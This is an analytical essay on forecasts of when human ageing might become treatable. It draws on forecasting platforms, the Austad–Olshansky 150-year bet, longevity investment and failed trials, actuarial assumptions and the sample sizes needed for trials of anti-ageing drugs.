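The respondents were 49 on average and expected to die at 87. The formula for American men gives a 49-year-old an average age at death of about 81. That six-year difference is about what a 50-year-old man would gain from the seven-year delay that Olshansky hopes for. But well-paid professionals already outlive the average, and a quarter of the respondents were women, so the respondents may not have been counting on any new treatment. Of those who answered a question about news of biomedical discoveries,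 70% said such news would only weakly affect how long they expected to live. A further 29 of the 100 said their companies would leave possible discoveries out of their estimates.

The survey is weak because fewer than one in ten members replied. A fifth of respondents thought taking part had changed their beliefs about their own life expectancy, so some of them probably hadn't thought much about the subject before.

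Public opinion also matters for the timing, because de Grey expects voters to demand a war on ageing once they see success in mice. Econlib (2013) quotes a Pew survey about treatments that would let the average American live to at least 120. In the survey, 41% thought such treatments would be good for society and 51% thought they would be bad, but 68% thought most people would want them. This is some evidence against a rush of public support, although people may answer differently once a treatment is available.

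### Diamandis's collection of predictions

Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions, collects predictions about longevity from well-known scientists and entrepreneurs. These people are included partly because of what they predict, so the collection is not a representative survey of leading experts. People who expect longevity escape velocity in the 2030s have an exciting prediction and give talks about it, whereas biologists who have no idea when it will come, or think it won't come this century, rarely announce their view.

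Suppose 50 out of 1,000 researchers expect escape velocity by 2035. If a collection includes one in five of those 50 but only one in a hundred of the other 950, it will contain about ten people from each group. A reader would think half the field expected this, when the true share was 5%.

The people in such a collection also influence one another. Diamandis founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, so early dates from both are not independent evidence. Diamandis also has a stake in early dates. According to The New Yorker, he has announced a prize of up to $81 million for a treatment that makes patients' muscles, brains and immune systems twenty years younger by 2030. His collection helps explain why some informed people are optimistic, but it can't be used to estimate how many are.

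### What Metaculus users expect

Metaculus has several questions about ageing. The table gives the most relevant ones, with the latest values available.

| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the first country has "longevity escape velocity, i.e. sustained increase of life expectancy of at least 1" | 142 | Median May 2054 | October 2025 |
| When any country has "a life expectancy at birth for both sexes of at least 100 years" | 103 | Median May 2060 | December 2024 |
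| "When will biological lifespans increase faster than 0.75 years per year?" | 72 | Median September 2063 | June 2026 |
| Whether "any medical interventions for healthy adults extend average lifespans by at least 25 years" by 1 January 2067 | 107 | 53% | June 2026 |
| "Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension treatment?" | 98 | 53% | June 2026 |
| "Will someone born before 2001 live to be 150?" | About 1,600 | 25% | July 2026 |

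In October 2025, Metaculus users expected lifespan gains of 0.75 years per year to arrive eight years later than gains of a full year per year, even though the lower target is easier. The dates would contradict each other if both questions were about life expectancy in a single country, but the title of the 0.75 question mentions "biological lifespans" and names no country. Someone who took it to mean the whole world could reasonably expect the first country to reach a full year per year before the world reached 0.75. But most of the forecasters probably didn't have this distinction in mind.

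The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will any country have a life expectancy at birth* (2019) is that a country will first reach a life expectancy of 100 in 2060, which is optimistic by demographers' standards. To meet that date, Japan's life expectancy would have to rise from about 84 years in 2019, a gain of 0.4 years per year. That is again faster than the pace that Olshansky's team calls radical. The forecasters also gave a 31% chance that no country would reach 100 before 2075.

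#### Small crowds

When a question has few forecasters, one or two people can move the median a long way. On Metaculus, the median date for national escape velocity was February 2058 in autumn 2024 and September 2050 at some point in 2025. Within weeks it had moved later again, to May 2054, while the number of forecasters rose from 140 to 142. Some of the earlier forecasters may also have changed their minds. A shift of nearly four years in a few weeks probably reflects who happened to update more than any news from biology.

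Three forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an FDA-approved diagnostic test that predicts individual response to longevity interventions* (2025) gave a 75% chance that such a test would be on sale and covered by insurers by 2030. On a similar question about a diagnostic for ageing trajectories, 24 forecasters put the chance at 12% in June 2026.

A larger crowd makes the median forecast steadier, but it doesn't correct a bias that the forecasters share. People who seek out questions about longevity escape velocity are probably more hopeful about it than people who don't.

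#### Forecasts that depend on AI

The forecast in Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension* (2024) has swung more than any of the others. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The forecast was 46% in autumn 2024, 35% in January 2025, 50% in February and 65% in October, and had fallen to 53% by June 2026. The title doesn't say how many years count as "radical life extension", so some of the disagreement may be about what the phrase means.

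*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, a 2023 post by a pseudonymous forecaster, shows how someone might arrive at such a figure. The forecaster assumed that if humanity survives AGI, it has an 80% chance of eventually solving ageing, and that success would take five years on average. In the model, 63% of successes come within five years, so the chance of solving ageing in that time is about 51%. Both inputs were guesses, and the forecaster chose the 80% "without much thinking about it". One reader objected that "running experiments on aging requires people to age", a problem Amodei also faces.

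The AGI forecast also fits badly with the one for 2067. If there is a 90% chance that AGI arrives by 2062, a 53% chance of success within five years of its arrival gives a 48% chance by 2067. The forecast for a 25-year gain by 2067 is 53%, which leaves only five percentage points for every other route, such as AGI in 2030 followed by a treatment in 2045. In October 2025 the two forecasts on Metaculus were 65% and 58%, which left nothing for other routes on the same assumption. The two questions may have different thresholds, and proving a 25-year gain could take longer than making a treatment available. Still, anyone who believes the first forecast should probably give a higher figure for the second.

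Metaculus users mostly expect AI far beyond human ability to arrive before escape velocity. They put the chance of that order at 89% in autumn 2024 (Mendonca, *Will artificial superintelligence precede the achievement of longevity escape velocity*) and at 92% a year later, if either event happens by 2300. Their dates for ageing therefore depend heavily on their dates for AI. These forecasts are not independent support for Kurzweil or Amodei, because they rest on much the same argument.

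Metaculus users disagree widely about de Grey's central idea, that the first good therapies will keep people alive for the next ones. In December 2024, their median forecast on the question *Will longevity escape velocity follow the development of effective life extending therapies?* was 43%, with a spread from 10% to 70%.

#### Questions that nobody will settle soon

Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong. Metaculus will not close its question on national escape velocity until 2500, so if the event is slow to come, today's forecasters will never learn whether they were right. An early version of the superintelligence question defined a therapy as leading to escape velocity if more than half of the 70-year-olds who took it soon after its invention were still alive fifty years later, so it would take about half a century to confirm that a therapy qualified.

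Forecasters also get little reward for careful work on distant questions. In 2022 Metaculus ran a tournament on 30 measures of human progress, including life expectancy in the G7 group of rich countries. It offered $8,000 for accurate forecasts one year ahead and another $8,000 for forecasts three years ahead. For forecasts ten, 30 and 100 years ahead, it paid only for good comments, $4,000 in all. In its summary of the forecasts, Metaculus has escape velocity achieved by 2122 but warns that accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. The average public question had only 19 forecasters.

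The scoring can even tempt people to give answers they don't believe. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a Metaculus user's half-joking advice to give human extinction the lowest possible probability, since nobody would be left to care about the lost points. With ageing, the temptation is to overstate the chance of escape velocity, because forecasters will probably die before losing any points if they are wrong but may live to enjoy the points if they are right.

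### Manifold's prices

Manifold users trade with play money, and the price of a share in an outcome is read as the probability of that outcome. The probabilities on ageing questions are often higher than demographers would accept. In January 2025, Manifold's *When will at least 5% of the world population be undergoing treatments* listed a 13% chance of a cure for ageing by 2030 and a 38% chance by 2050. Traders in *Will US life expectancy in 2050 be 100 or above?* put the chance at 26%. Reaching 100 would require American death rates to fall by about 83% in roughly a quarter of a century.

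Some of these markets are too small or too vague to mean much. Manifold's *By which year will AI significantly extend the human lifespan* had 11 traders, and the probabilities for its periods added up to about 230%, although only one period can be right. The market on whether one living person will reach escape velocity stood at 48% with 51 traders. Its creator wrote it to start discussion at a conference and apologised for the loose criteria. Manifold users were still asking how anyone would judge it, and one asked whether a single good year would count.

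When a market's payout is a century away, its price can stay wrong for decades because traders have little to gain by correcting it. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will anybody born before 2000 live to be 150?* stood at 58%, so a share in "no" cost about 42% of what it would pay in 2150. A trader who was certain of "no" would earn only about 0.7% a year by buying it.

A second market, Manifold's *Will someone born before 2001 live to be 150?*, stood at 48% in March 2026. It covers one more year of births than the 58% market, so on the same criteria it should have the higher price, but the 58% market counts time a person spends as an uploaded mind. One trader called the two "virtually equivalent" and another called their criteria completely different.

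### The bet on a 150-year-old

These markets are modelled on a bet between two of the researchers. In 2000 an article quoted Steven Austad as saying that the first person to reach 150 was probably already alive. According to The Herald, Jay Olshansky assumed the reporter had misquoted Austad and rang to check. Austad stood by the remark, and on 15 September 2000 each of them put $150 into an investment fund.

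Austad wins his bet with Olshansky if anyone born before 2001 reaches 150 by 1 January 2150 with their mind intact. The head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science will pick three scientists as judges. The money goes to the winner's descendants or to a university he has named, according to Mainebiz. An early report by McCann, in *Wanna Bet?*, gave Olshansky's upper limit for human lifespan as 130. The two men doubled their stakes in 2016, after a study in Nature suggested that human lifespan had reached its limit.

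By then the original $300 had grown to $1,275, or by about 9.5% a year, according to the Nature report quoted in Fight Aging!'s *The Long Term Wager on Living to 150* (2016). With the new $300 added, the same growth until 2150 would produce about $280 million. At 7% a year the fund would reach only about $13 million, and reaching the $1 billion in the title of USC Leonard Davis School's *The 1 billion wager* (2025) would take more than 10%. If prices rise by 3% a year, $280 million in 2150 will buy what about $5.5 million bought in 2016.

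It is hard to tell from the stakes how sure either man is. At even odds, the bet makes sense for Austad if he thinks his chance of winning is above 50%, and for Olshansky if he thinks Austad's chance is below 50%. Each has risked $300 that he never expected to get back himself.

Despite their bet, both told Nature that they expect medicine to slow ageing, and Olshansky thinks "it will happen in our lifetime", as quoted in Briefly's *Could humans live to 150?* They disagree about how large the effect will be and how soon it will reach enough people.

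Austad could win with a much weaker treatment than de Grey has in mind, because only one person has to reach 150. Under the formula for American men, a drug that slowed ageing by 40% from the age of 50 would add about 12 years to the average user's life, and about two users in a million would live to 150. If 100 million people took it, about 200 would reach that age, and Austad would win provided that the drug was in wide use by about 2050. If the drug slowed ageing by only 20%, enough for the seven-year delay by the age of 85, almost certainly none of them would reach 150. These figures are rough, because nobody knows whether the formula would hold for people taking such a drug.

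For the same reason, Metaculus' forecast of only 25% for *Will someone born before 2001 live to be 150?* is odd beside the 53% forecast for a 25-year gain by 2067. A gain that large, followed by another 83 years of medical research, would make it likely that at least one person reaches 150. Both forecasts can be right only if the chance of that, given such a gain, is below 50%. The 25% comes from about 1,600 forecasters and the 53% from 107, so the larger and probably less enthusiastic group is more sceptical.

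The smallest group of forecasters, with 18 members, is the most hopeful. Their median answer to Metaculus' *When will the first person reach 150 years of age?* (2024) is 2134. Anyone who turns 150 by then was born by 1984, so this group gives Austad at least a 50% chance, twice what the larger group gives him. Unlike the two escape velocity dates, the two groups' forecasts can't both be right on any ordinary reading of the wording.

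The bet won't provide early evidence of a breakthrough, because nobody can reach 150 before 2059. The oldest living person, Ethel Caterham, turned 117 on 21 August 2026, according to Super Age. A win for Olshansky also wouldn't prove that ageing is untreatable. If researchers learned to reverse ageing in 2120, everyone born before 2001 would already be at least 119, so Olshansky's descendants would probably still collect the money.

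## What investors' money says about timing

Investors have put billions of dollars into companies that work on ageing, whereas Austad and Olshansky have each staked $300 on their bet and Metaculus users risk only points. But these investments are hard to read as a forecast of when ageing will be treatable, because nearly all of the companies are developing drugs for particular diseases. Investors can profit from such a drug even if nobody ever treats ageing itself.

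### Calico and Altos Labs

Google's co-founder Larry Page began funding Calico in 2013 to look for treatments for ageing, and the drug company AbbVie joined a year later. By 2022 AbbVie had put in $1.75 billion, according to Fierce Biotech's *AbbVie to end Calico collab after 11-year run, plans layoffs*. Each partner committed $500 million when they renewed the deal in 2018 and again in 2021. If they also split the original $1.5 billion evenly, the programme's total budget was $3.5 billion.

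In eleven years the partners brought five drugs into human trials, for cancer and diseases of the nervous system. In early 2025 the main one, fosigotifator, failed to slow ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control the muscles. AbbVie ended the partnership that November. The following May, Calico (2026) announced a new partner, Nexo Therapeutics, and still described itself as focused on ageing. After 13 years it has no approved drug for any condition.

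Altos Labs, which works on cell rejuvenation, launched on 19 January 2022 with $3 billion in committed funding, according to BioWorld. Some of the money reportedly came from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Altos is probably the largest biotech start-up ever. Its *About* page describes its mission as reversing "disease, injury and the disabilities that occur throughout life", but gives no date.

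Endpoints News' *Not an anti-aging play?* reports that Rick Klausner, who brought Altos together, said it was neither an ageing company nor a longevity company, but that its top scientist thought it could prevent ageing in 20 years. The scientist appears to have said this in about 2022, which would mean the early 2040s. An investor could have backed Altos without believing the 20-year forecast, so the $3 billion doesn't show how many of its backers believed it.

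Altos has been studying rejuvenation in the kidney, heart and liver. Sullivan's *Is Altos Labs gearing up for clinical trials?* discusses Altos's choice of Joan Mannick, who ran the everolimus trials in older people, as chief medical officer. A first trial may therefore be close, but Fight Aging!'s *Partial Reprogramming Concern Altos Labs is Becoming Less Stealthy* (2026) points out that 15 years from early research to approval is normal. Counting from Altos's launch, that would put its first approved drug in about 2037, probably for a disease of one organ.

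### Retro, NewLimit and Life Biosciences

Retro Biosciences has the more specific aim of adding ten years to healthy human lifespan. Joe Betts-LaCroix founded it with $180 million from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whom *Joe Betts-Lacroix on Retro Bio and Its Recent AI Advancement* describes as a friend of Betts-LaCroix. If ten more healthy years also meant ten more years of life, death rates at every age would have to fall by about 57% under the formula for American men. Retro has not said when it expects to reach its goal.

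In January 2025 Retro Biosciences was trying to raise $1 billion for trials of three drugs, according to Fortune (2025). Sixteen months later, the company's *Next Phase* (2026) announced the "initial close" of a funding round that valued it at $1.8 billion before the new money, but did not give the amount raised. Retro's first drug, RTR242, is a pill meant to treat Alzheimer's disease by restarting the cell's own waste disposal. Longevity.Technology's *Retro Bio commences first-in-human trial* describes a safety study in healthy volunteers in Adelaide, Australia.

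Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, and two partners founded NewLimit in 2021. The company says it first expected to need more than a decade to get a product into human trials, but it now plans to begin them in 2027. Its chief executive, Jacob Kimmel, had allowed three or four years to find a combination of proteins that makes old liver cells behave like young ones, but he says in Fierce Biotech's *New heights for NewLimit as anti-aging biotech nabs $435M* that the company found it within months. Old mice normally lie sedated for hours after a dose of alcohol, but old mice given the combination coped about as well as young ones.

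This is a rare case of a date in ageing research moving several years closer. But the date is only for the start of a first trial, which will treat people with fatty livers. NewLimit plans to follow it with a trial in alcohol-related liver disease.

Investors responded quickly. Athletech News lists funding rounds of $40 million in 2023, $130 million in May 2025 and $45 million later that year. The $435 million round in June 2026 brought the total for these four rounds to $650 million. Quartz (2026) puts the company's value at $3.1 billion, more than triple its value a year earlier, although no patient has yet taken its drug.

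Life Biosciences is further ahead with much less money. It had fewer than 20 staff when the FDA cleared ER-100 for testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As billionaires chase immortality, this startup cofounded by a Harvard genetics professor*). In April 2026 it raised $80 million, enough to finish its safety trial and operate into the second half of 2027 (Chowdhry, 2026, *Life Biosciences*). Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, reported on the first patients in October. The company will have to raise more money before running a large test of whether the treatment works.

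David Sinclair, who co-founded the company, told National Geographic that the eye was "a great place to start", partly because the FDA likes enclosed spaces for safety reasons. He hopes ER-100 will be a first step towards reversing ageing altogether. But Axios' *Longevity medicine's do-or-die moment* (2026) explains that any later trial will have to show that the drug treats glaucoma, not that it slows ageing.

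Saudi Arabia created the Hevolution Foundation as a non-profit. In 2022 the foundation's leaders spoke of spending up to $1 billion a year on ageing research and companies, but by early 2025 it had reported commitments of only about $400 million in total. Because the foundation has government backing and doesn't need to make a profit, its spending is better evidence of what the Saudi government wants than of what it expects.

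### How much money goes in each year

Longevity.Technology, a British research and media company, publishes the longest series of funding totals. AgeTech World reports the company's figures for 2020 to 2022. *Longevity Investment More Than Doubled to $8.5bn in 2024* (2025) gives the figures for 2023 and 2024, and Longevity.Technology's *Longevity biotech investment 2026* gives those for 2025.

| Year | Total, in billions of dollars | Deals |
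|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.0 | 148 |
| 2021 | 6.2 | 190 |
| 2022 | 5.2 | 130 |
| 2023 | 3.8 | 331 |
| 2024 | 8.5 | 325 |
| 2025 | 5.7 | About 170 |

The number of deals more than doubled in 2023 while the total invested fell, which suggests that the company had begun to count more kinds of deal. The 2024 report covers 25 areas and includes $200 million for the maker of the Oura smart ring, which tracks sleep and heart rate but is not a treatment. The 2025 figure comes from a chatbot that searches the company's database of biotech firms, so the fall from 2024 may not be real.

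New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the longevity market?* uses a narrower count, which puts funding at $577 million in 2024, about a fifteenth of the other total, and $2.2 billion in 2025. By this count, funding almost quadrupled in 2025, while the other series shows it falling by a third. Nearly half of the $2.2 billion is the $1 billion that Retro was still trying to raise.

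Single deals can also distort the totals. Longevity.Technology counts $3.74 billion for the first quarter of 2026, 56% more than a year earlier, but $1.5 billion of that came from one deal, by PrimeGen. Without it, the total would have fallen slightly. The median deal was about $22 million.

Even the largest yearly total is small compared with the cost of developing drugs. Estimates of the average cost of bringing one new drug to market, including failures, mostly fall between $1 billion and $3 billion. The $8.5 billion invested in 2024 would therefore pay for roughly three to eight new drugs, and only if companies spent all of it on drugs.

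### What founders say about dates

Founders rarely give a date for treating ageing, and when they do, they are usually speaking to investors. Zhavoronkov, for example, said at an investment event in Singapore in February 2025 that he hoped ageing would be controllable by 2045 to 2055. Bank of America's *Lengthening longevity* reports that he also predicted that living to 120 in good health would become commonplace. His company, which develops what he calls dual-purpose drugs, meant to treat a disease and ageing together, sold shares to the public in Hong Kong ten months after the event.

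He may well be sincere, since founding a company takes a lot of time and money to spend on a belief he doesn't hold. But he gains if investors believe him and loses little if ageing is still uncontrolled in 2055. A founder also has reason to choose a date near enough to interest investors but too far off for them to check before they decide.

Investors who act on such optimism can wait decades for it to prove right. Another speaker at the event, Simone Fishburn, editor in chief of the trade publication BioCentury, said of research on the brain, "I've been saying that it's about to take off for about 25 years." She added that now it really was, and she may be right.

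Dates for a company's next trial, such as NewLimit's 2027, deserve more trust because investors will soon find out whether the company has met them. Kimmel gives no year for treating ageing, and he told Fierce Biotech that "over-salesmanship" had driven many talented researchers out of the field.

### What an investment reveals

Suppose an investor puts $100 million into a company working on ageing. If the company succeeds, the investor gets $5 billion back after 12 years, and otherwise gets nothing. The investor wants an average return of 20% a year, allowing for the chance of failure.

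At 20% a year, $100 million grows to 100 × 1.2^12, or about $892 million, in 12 years, so the investment has to return at least that much on average. Since success pays $5 billion, the investor breaks even when the chance of success is 892 / 5,000, or about 18%. Someone who thinks the company will probably fail can therefore still be right to invest.

The break-even chance also depends heavily on the terms.

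| Terms of the bet | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| $5 billion after 12 years, 20% yearly return | 18% |
| $20 billion after 12 years, 20% yearly return | 4.5% |
| $5 billion after 18 years, 20% yearly return | 53% |
| $5 billion after 12 years, 5% yearly return | 3.6% |

Nobody outside NewLimit knows which of these rows its investors have in mind. Its $3.1 billion valuation could reflect a good chance of a useful liver drug, or a tiny chance of a drug against ageing that would be worth hundreds of billions.

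An investor also doesn't need every bet to work. If ten independent companies each have an 18% chance of success, the investor can expect about eight to fail and still have an 86% chance that at least one succeeds.

The third row shows why few investors will pay for a long trial. A six-year delay triples the chance of success they need, and testing whether a drug makes healthy people live longer could easily add more than six years. Most venture capital funds also have to return their investors' money after about ten years. A fund that invests in a company in 2027 needs it to be sold or listed on a stock market by about 2037, which a drug for liver disease or glaucoma could make possible.

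Success of that kind may not bring a treatment for ageing much closer. Suppose a company has an 18% chance of producing a valuable disease drug, and such a drug has a 10% chance of also slowing ageing in the whole body. The 18% chance is enough for the fund to break even, but the chance of a treatment for ageing is under 2%.

Investors can make money even when the drug fails. Sirtris, an earlier company that Sinclair co-founded, worked on compounds related to resveratrol, a substance in red wine that was supposed to activate sirtuins. Sirtris sold shares to the public at $10 each in 2007. GlaxoSmithKline bought the company a year later for $720 million, or $22.50 a share, so investors who bought at the offering and held their shares more than doubled their money. The loss fell on GlaxoSmithKline, which gave up on the leading drug in 2010 and closed the Sirtris site in 2013.

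#### Why a billionaire might pay more

Altman, Armstrong and Bezos can also invest in the hope of living longer themselves, and they have more money than they could spend in a normal lifetime. Someone with $20 billion who would give up half of it for ten more healthy years should be willing to pay $180 million for a 1.8% chance of getting them, even if the investment returns nothing.

A fund manager can't reason this way with other people's savings. Someone investing their own money may put in a very large sum because they badly want a treatment, even if they think success is unlikely. A 40-year-old billionaire could also benefit from a treatment that arrives in 2060, so an investor who hopes to benefit personally doesn't necessarily expect one in the 2030s.

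Wealthy backers can also change their minds before the research has had time to produce results. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, gave more than $400 million to ageing research through his medical foundation, which stopped making new grants in that field in 2013. Fight Aging! cites that foundation and Calico as reasons for Altos's backers to worry that they too are spending heavily without visible results.

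### Failed trials and closed companies

Several companies have tested a drug in patients, but all of the trials below were for a disease, not for ageing itself.

| Company | Drug and target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sirtris | SRT501, for a blood cancer | GlaxoSmithKline stopped development in 2010 after some patients had kidney failure |
| resTORbio | RTB101, to prevent respiratory illness in people aged 65 and over | No better than a placebo (November 2019) |
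| Unity Biotechnology | UBX0101, a senolytic for arthritis of the knee | No better than a placebo (August 2020) |
| Unity Biotechnology | UBX1325, a senolytic for diabetic eye disease | Missed its main goal against the standard drug (March 2025) |
| BioAge | Azelaprag, for obesity, alongside an existing weight-loss drug | BioAge stopped the trial after signs of liver damage (December 2024) |
| Calico and AbbVie | Fosigotifator, for ALS | Did not significantly slow the disease (early 2025) |

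Mannick helped to found resTORbio, whose drug RTB101 reduced laboratory-confirmed infections without reducing the number of people who fell ill. The company raised $163 million, according to New Market Pitch's *Which startups have raised the most funding in the longevity market?*, and listed on the stock market in January 2018. Less than two years later its main trial failed. In 2020 it merged with Adicet Bio, leaving its investors with shares in a company that develops cell therapies for cancer.

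Unity was the best-known company working on senolytics. After the knee trial failed, it turned to the eye. When the eye drug also disappointed, it laid off its staff and began to close down in 2025. New Market Pitch's *What is the real market size of the longevity market?* reports that Unity's value fell from nearly $300 million to under $4 million.

BioAge looks for drug targets by studying people who stay healthy into old age. It raised $198 million when it listed on the stock market in September 2024, about ten weeks before it stopped the azelaprag trial. It has since dropped that drug and is now working on one against inflammation.

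The six drugs in the table are too few to show whether companies working on ageing are worse than others at making drugs. More than 90% of all drugs that enter human trials fail, according to Bank of America. If each of the six had a 10% chance of reaching the market, there would be a 53% chance that all six would fail.

Most of the trials also did not test the companies' larger ideas. Unity, for example, injected its senolytic into a single knee, so its trial could not show what clearing senescent cells from the whole body would do. The failures are stronger evidence that progress is slow. Each time, a company spent years on one disease and then had to start again with another drug or target, or give up. A forecast that allows time for only one attempt before 2035 does not account for such failures.

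### What insurers and pension funds assume

Pension funds and insurers that sell annuities (a guaranteed income for life) lose money when people live longer than expected, so their interest is the opposite of a biotech founder's.

British pension funds commonly assume that death rates will fall in the long run by 1.25% to 1.5% a year. The American Society of Actuaries' 2021 scale uses a long-term rate of decline of 1.35% a year up to age 62, 1.1% at 80, 0.4% at 95 and zero from 115. Actuaries therefore assume that death rates will fall at roughly the pace seen in the longest-lived populations between 1990 and 2019, about 1.2% a year at ages 65 and over.

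Under the formula for American men, a 65-year-old can expect to live about 18.9 more years if death rates stay fixed, and 20.6 if they fall by 1.25% a year. For a 60-year-old to reach escape velocity, death rates would have to fall by about 10% a year, eight times as fast. None of these standard assumptions includes a breakthrough against ageing.

Insurers do allow for drugs that already work. In 2025 the reinsurer Swiss Re estimated that the new weight-loss drugs could reduce American death rates by 6.4% by 2045. A fall of that size would give a person the death risk of someone about nine months younger. That is about a ninth of Olshansky's seven-year delay, even though these are among the most successful new drugs in decades.

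The European Union's standard rules also require insurers to hold enough capital to survive an immediate and permanent 20% fall in death rates. The rules are meant to cover losses expected only once in 200 years. A 20% fall would add about two years to the remaining life expectancy of a 65-year-old man. If a drug gave him the full seven-year delay at once, he would gain about 5.4 years, and his pension would have to last 28% longer. A real drug would probably work more gradually, so insurers would have time to raise the price of new annuities, but they couldn't raise the price of those already sold.

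Commercial and regulatory pressures still bias the insurers' view. An employer pays less into its pension fund if the fund assumes shorter lives, and an insurer that raises its prices to cover a breakthrough nobody else expects will lose customers to its rivals. Actuaries also need evidence they can defend to a regulator, and nobody has data on people whose ageing has been slowed by a drug.

Most importantly, pension funds and insurers have little reason to care about a late breakthrough. Under the formula for American men, only about a third of those who are 70 today will still be alive in 2045. Younger members will draw pensions for much longer, but at 5% interest a fund needs less than six cents today to pay a dollar in 2085. The standard assumptions are therefore some evidence against a large fall in death rates in the next 10 to 15 years, but an actuary who expected a cure for ageing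 in the 2060s could use them with hardly any effect on this year's accounts.

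## How long it takes to show that a treatment works

Actuaries will not allow for a drug against ageing until there is data on it, and collecting that data could take longer than inventing the drug. The early forecasts leave little time for collecting it, but Austad and his colleagues expect this to take decades.

### The ordinary route to approval

Before testing a drug in people, researchers choose a target in the body, find a molecule that acts on it and check its safety in animals. A team at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated in 2010 that these steps take about five and a half years. The trade group BIO and two research firms studied the later stages by analysing drugs in trials from 2011 to 2020.

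| Stage | Average length | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety, in a small group | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit in patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3: large trials of benefit and harm | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% |

The stages take 10.5 years in total, and about 8% of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. Most failures happen in phase 2, when a drug first has to help patients.

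At the average pace, a drug approved at the end of 2032 would have entered human trials in mid-2022, and a drug approved at the end of 2040 could enter them as late as mid-2030. Some are approved much faster, as the COVID vaccines were. Researchers can also skip much of the early work by using a drug that doctors already prescribe, such as metformin or rapamycin.

### Why ageing is harder to test than a disease

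A trial of a blood-pressure drug can measure blood pressure after a few weeks, and regulators accept the result because decades of trials have linked lower blood pressure to fewer strokes. They accept no such measurement for ageing, so researchers have to wait for participants to fall ill or die, and most do neither in any one year. The participants are also fairly healthy, so they will tolerate fewer side effects than cancer patients.

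Another obstacle is that regulators assess treatments for specific diseases. Andrew Brack of ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, says researchers have been "forced to treat an age-related disease rather than aging itself" (Barshop Institute, 2026).

The simplest test of a drug against ageing is whether fewer of the people who take it die. Suppose a trial enrols people aged 70 whose yearly death rate is 2% and doubles with every eight years of age. Half of them take a drug that cuts their death rate by 20%, the other half take a placebo, and researchers follow everyone for five years.

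By the end of the trial, about 11.8% of the placebo group and 9.5% of the drug group will have died. With 3,000 people in each group, that is roughly 353 deaths against 286, a difference of 67. But luck alone would often produce a difference of 20 or 30 deaths between two identical groups. The usual standard for a "significant" difference, which a drug with no effect has a 5% chance of meeting, requires a gap of at least 47 deaths. A drug that prevents 67 deaths on average will meet that standard about 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. The trial therefore needs about 6,000 people to reach that power.

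The number of people needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the shares of the placebo and drug groups that die. The difference between p and q is squared, so halving a drug's effect makes the trial about four times as large.

| Age at the start | Effect of the drug | Years of follow-up | People in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Death rate 20% lower | 5 | 3,000 |
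| 70 | Death rate 10% lower | 5 | 12,600 |
| 60 | Death rate 20% lower | 5 | 6,900 |
| 50 | Death rate 20% lower | 5 | 16,100 |
| 70 | Death rate 20% lower | 1 | 17,100 |
| 70 | Ageing 20% slower | 5 | 64,000 |
| 70 | Ageing 20% slower | 10 | 6,300 |

Real trials need more people than this because some participants stop taking the drug. If a fifth of the drug group stopped taking it at the start, the number needed would rise from 3,000 to about 4,800.

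The last two rows matter most for geroscience. After five years of treatment, a drug that slows ageing by 20% has delayed it by only one year and lowered the death rate by just 8%. A trial therefore has to be either enormous or very long, since doubling its length cuts the number of people needed to a tenth.

At the May 2026 meeting, David Allison defended length of life as the most credible outcome. He prefers large trials. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation, he described experiments in which his laboratory counted deaths in very large groups of rodents over a short period. The results agreed well with those from studies that waited for most of the animals to die. The same method could work in people if a drug cut the death rate at once, although a one-year trial would need about 34,000 participants. Such a trial would almost certainly miss a drug that only slowed ageing.

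### Counting illnesses as well as deaths

A trial can be smaller if it counts several outcomes together. TAME, the proposed metformin trial, would count heart attacks and similar emergencies, heart failure, stroke, most cancers, dementia or milder cognitive decline, and death. Its designers calculated that 3,000 people in total, followed for five years, would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in these events, if about 23% of the placebo group had at least one of them in that time. Only about half that share would die, and a trial that counted only deaths would need twice as many people.

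But a combined total is harder to interpret. If metformin prevented heart attacks and nothing else, the total could still fall, even though metformin would only be a heart drug.

*Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials* shows that experts are far from agreeing on what to count. Twenty-eight of them discussed the problem in focus groups in 2023. In a survey that winter, 66% agreement counted as consensus. They agreed that a trial should measure several aspects of health (84%) and that different trials should use the same outcomes where possible (87%). But only 58% thought that delaying many diseases with little in common except age would show that a drug had slowed ageing, so TAME's central claim fell short of consensus. Only 38% wanted deaths from age-related diseases in the main outcome, which puts most of the panel at odds with Allison.

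Many researchers would rather measure what people can do. Austad told an interviewer from the Barshop Institute that better health is easier to measure than longer life. At the May 2026 meeting, John Beard of Columbia University argued for using intrinsic capacity, the measure of physical and mental abilities that the San Antonio trial will use. It declines with age and predicts who will die or need care, so a trial could detect a benefit before anyone became seriously ill.

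Another candidate is an index that counts a person's health problems, of whatever kind. Stephen Kritchevsky of Wake Forest University told the meeting that a diet and exercise programme had improved this index in a trial called Look AHEAD, and that the benefit persisted eight years after the programme ended. But the researchers stopped the programme early, in 2012, because it had not reduced heart attacks and strokes in people with type 2 diabetes. A better score may still be worth having, but it doesn't guarantee that people will avoid the diseases most likely to kill them.

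A good drug can also fail in a trial that measures a poorly chosen outcome. Joan Mannick thinks this partly explains why RTB101 failed in older people. The final trial counted a wide range of respiratory symptoms, many of them unrelated to a confirmed infection. She co-founded the company that ran the trial, so she has reason to prefer this explanation, but the earlier fall in laboratory-confirmed infections supports it.

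### What a biomarker would have to prove

A reliable biomarker would save far more time than a combined outcome. Low bone density, for example, leads to fractures, and a trial that measures density can be much smaller than one that counts fractures. But in early 2025, after decades of osteoporosis drug trials, the FDA was still completing its review of bone density as a substitute for fractures.

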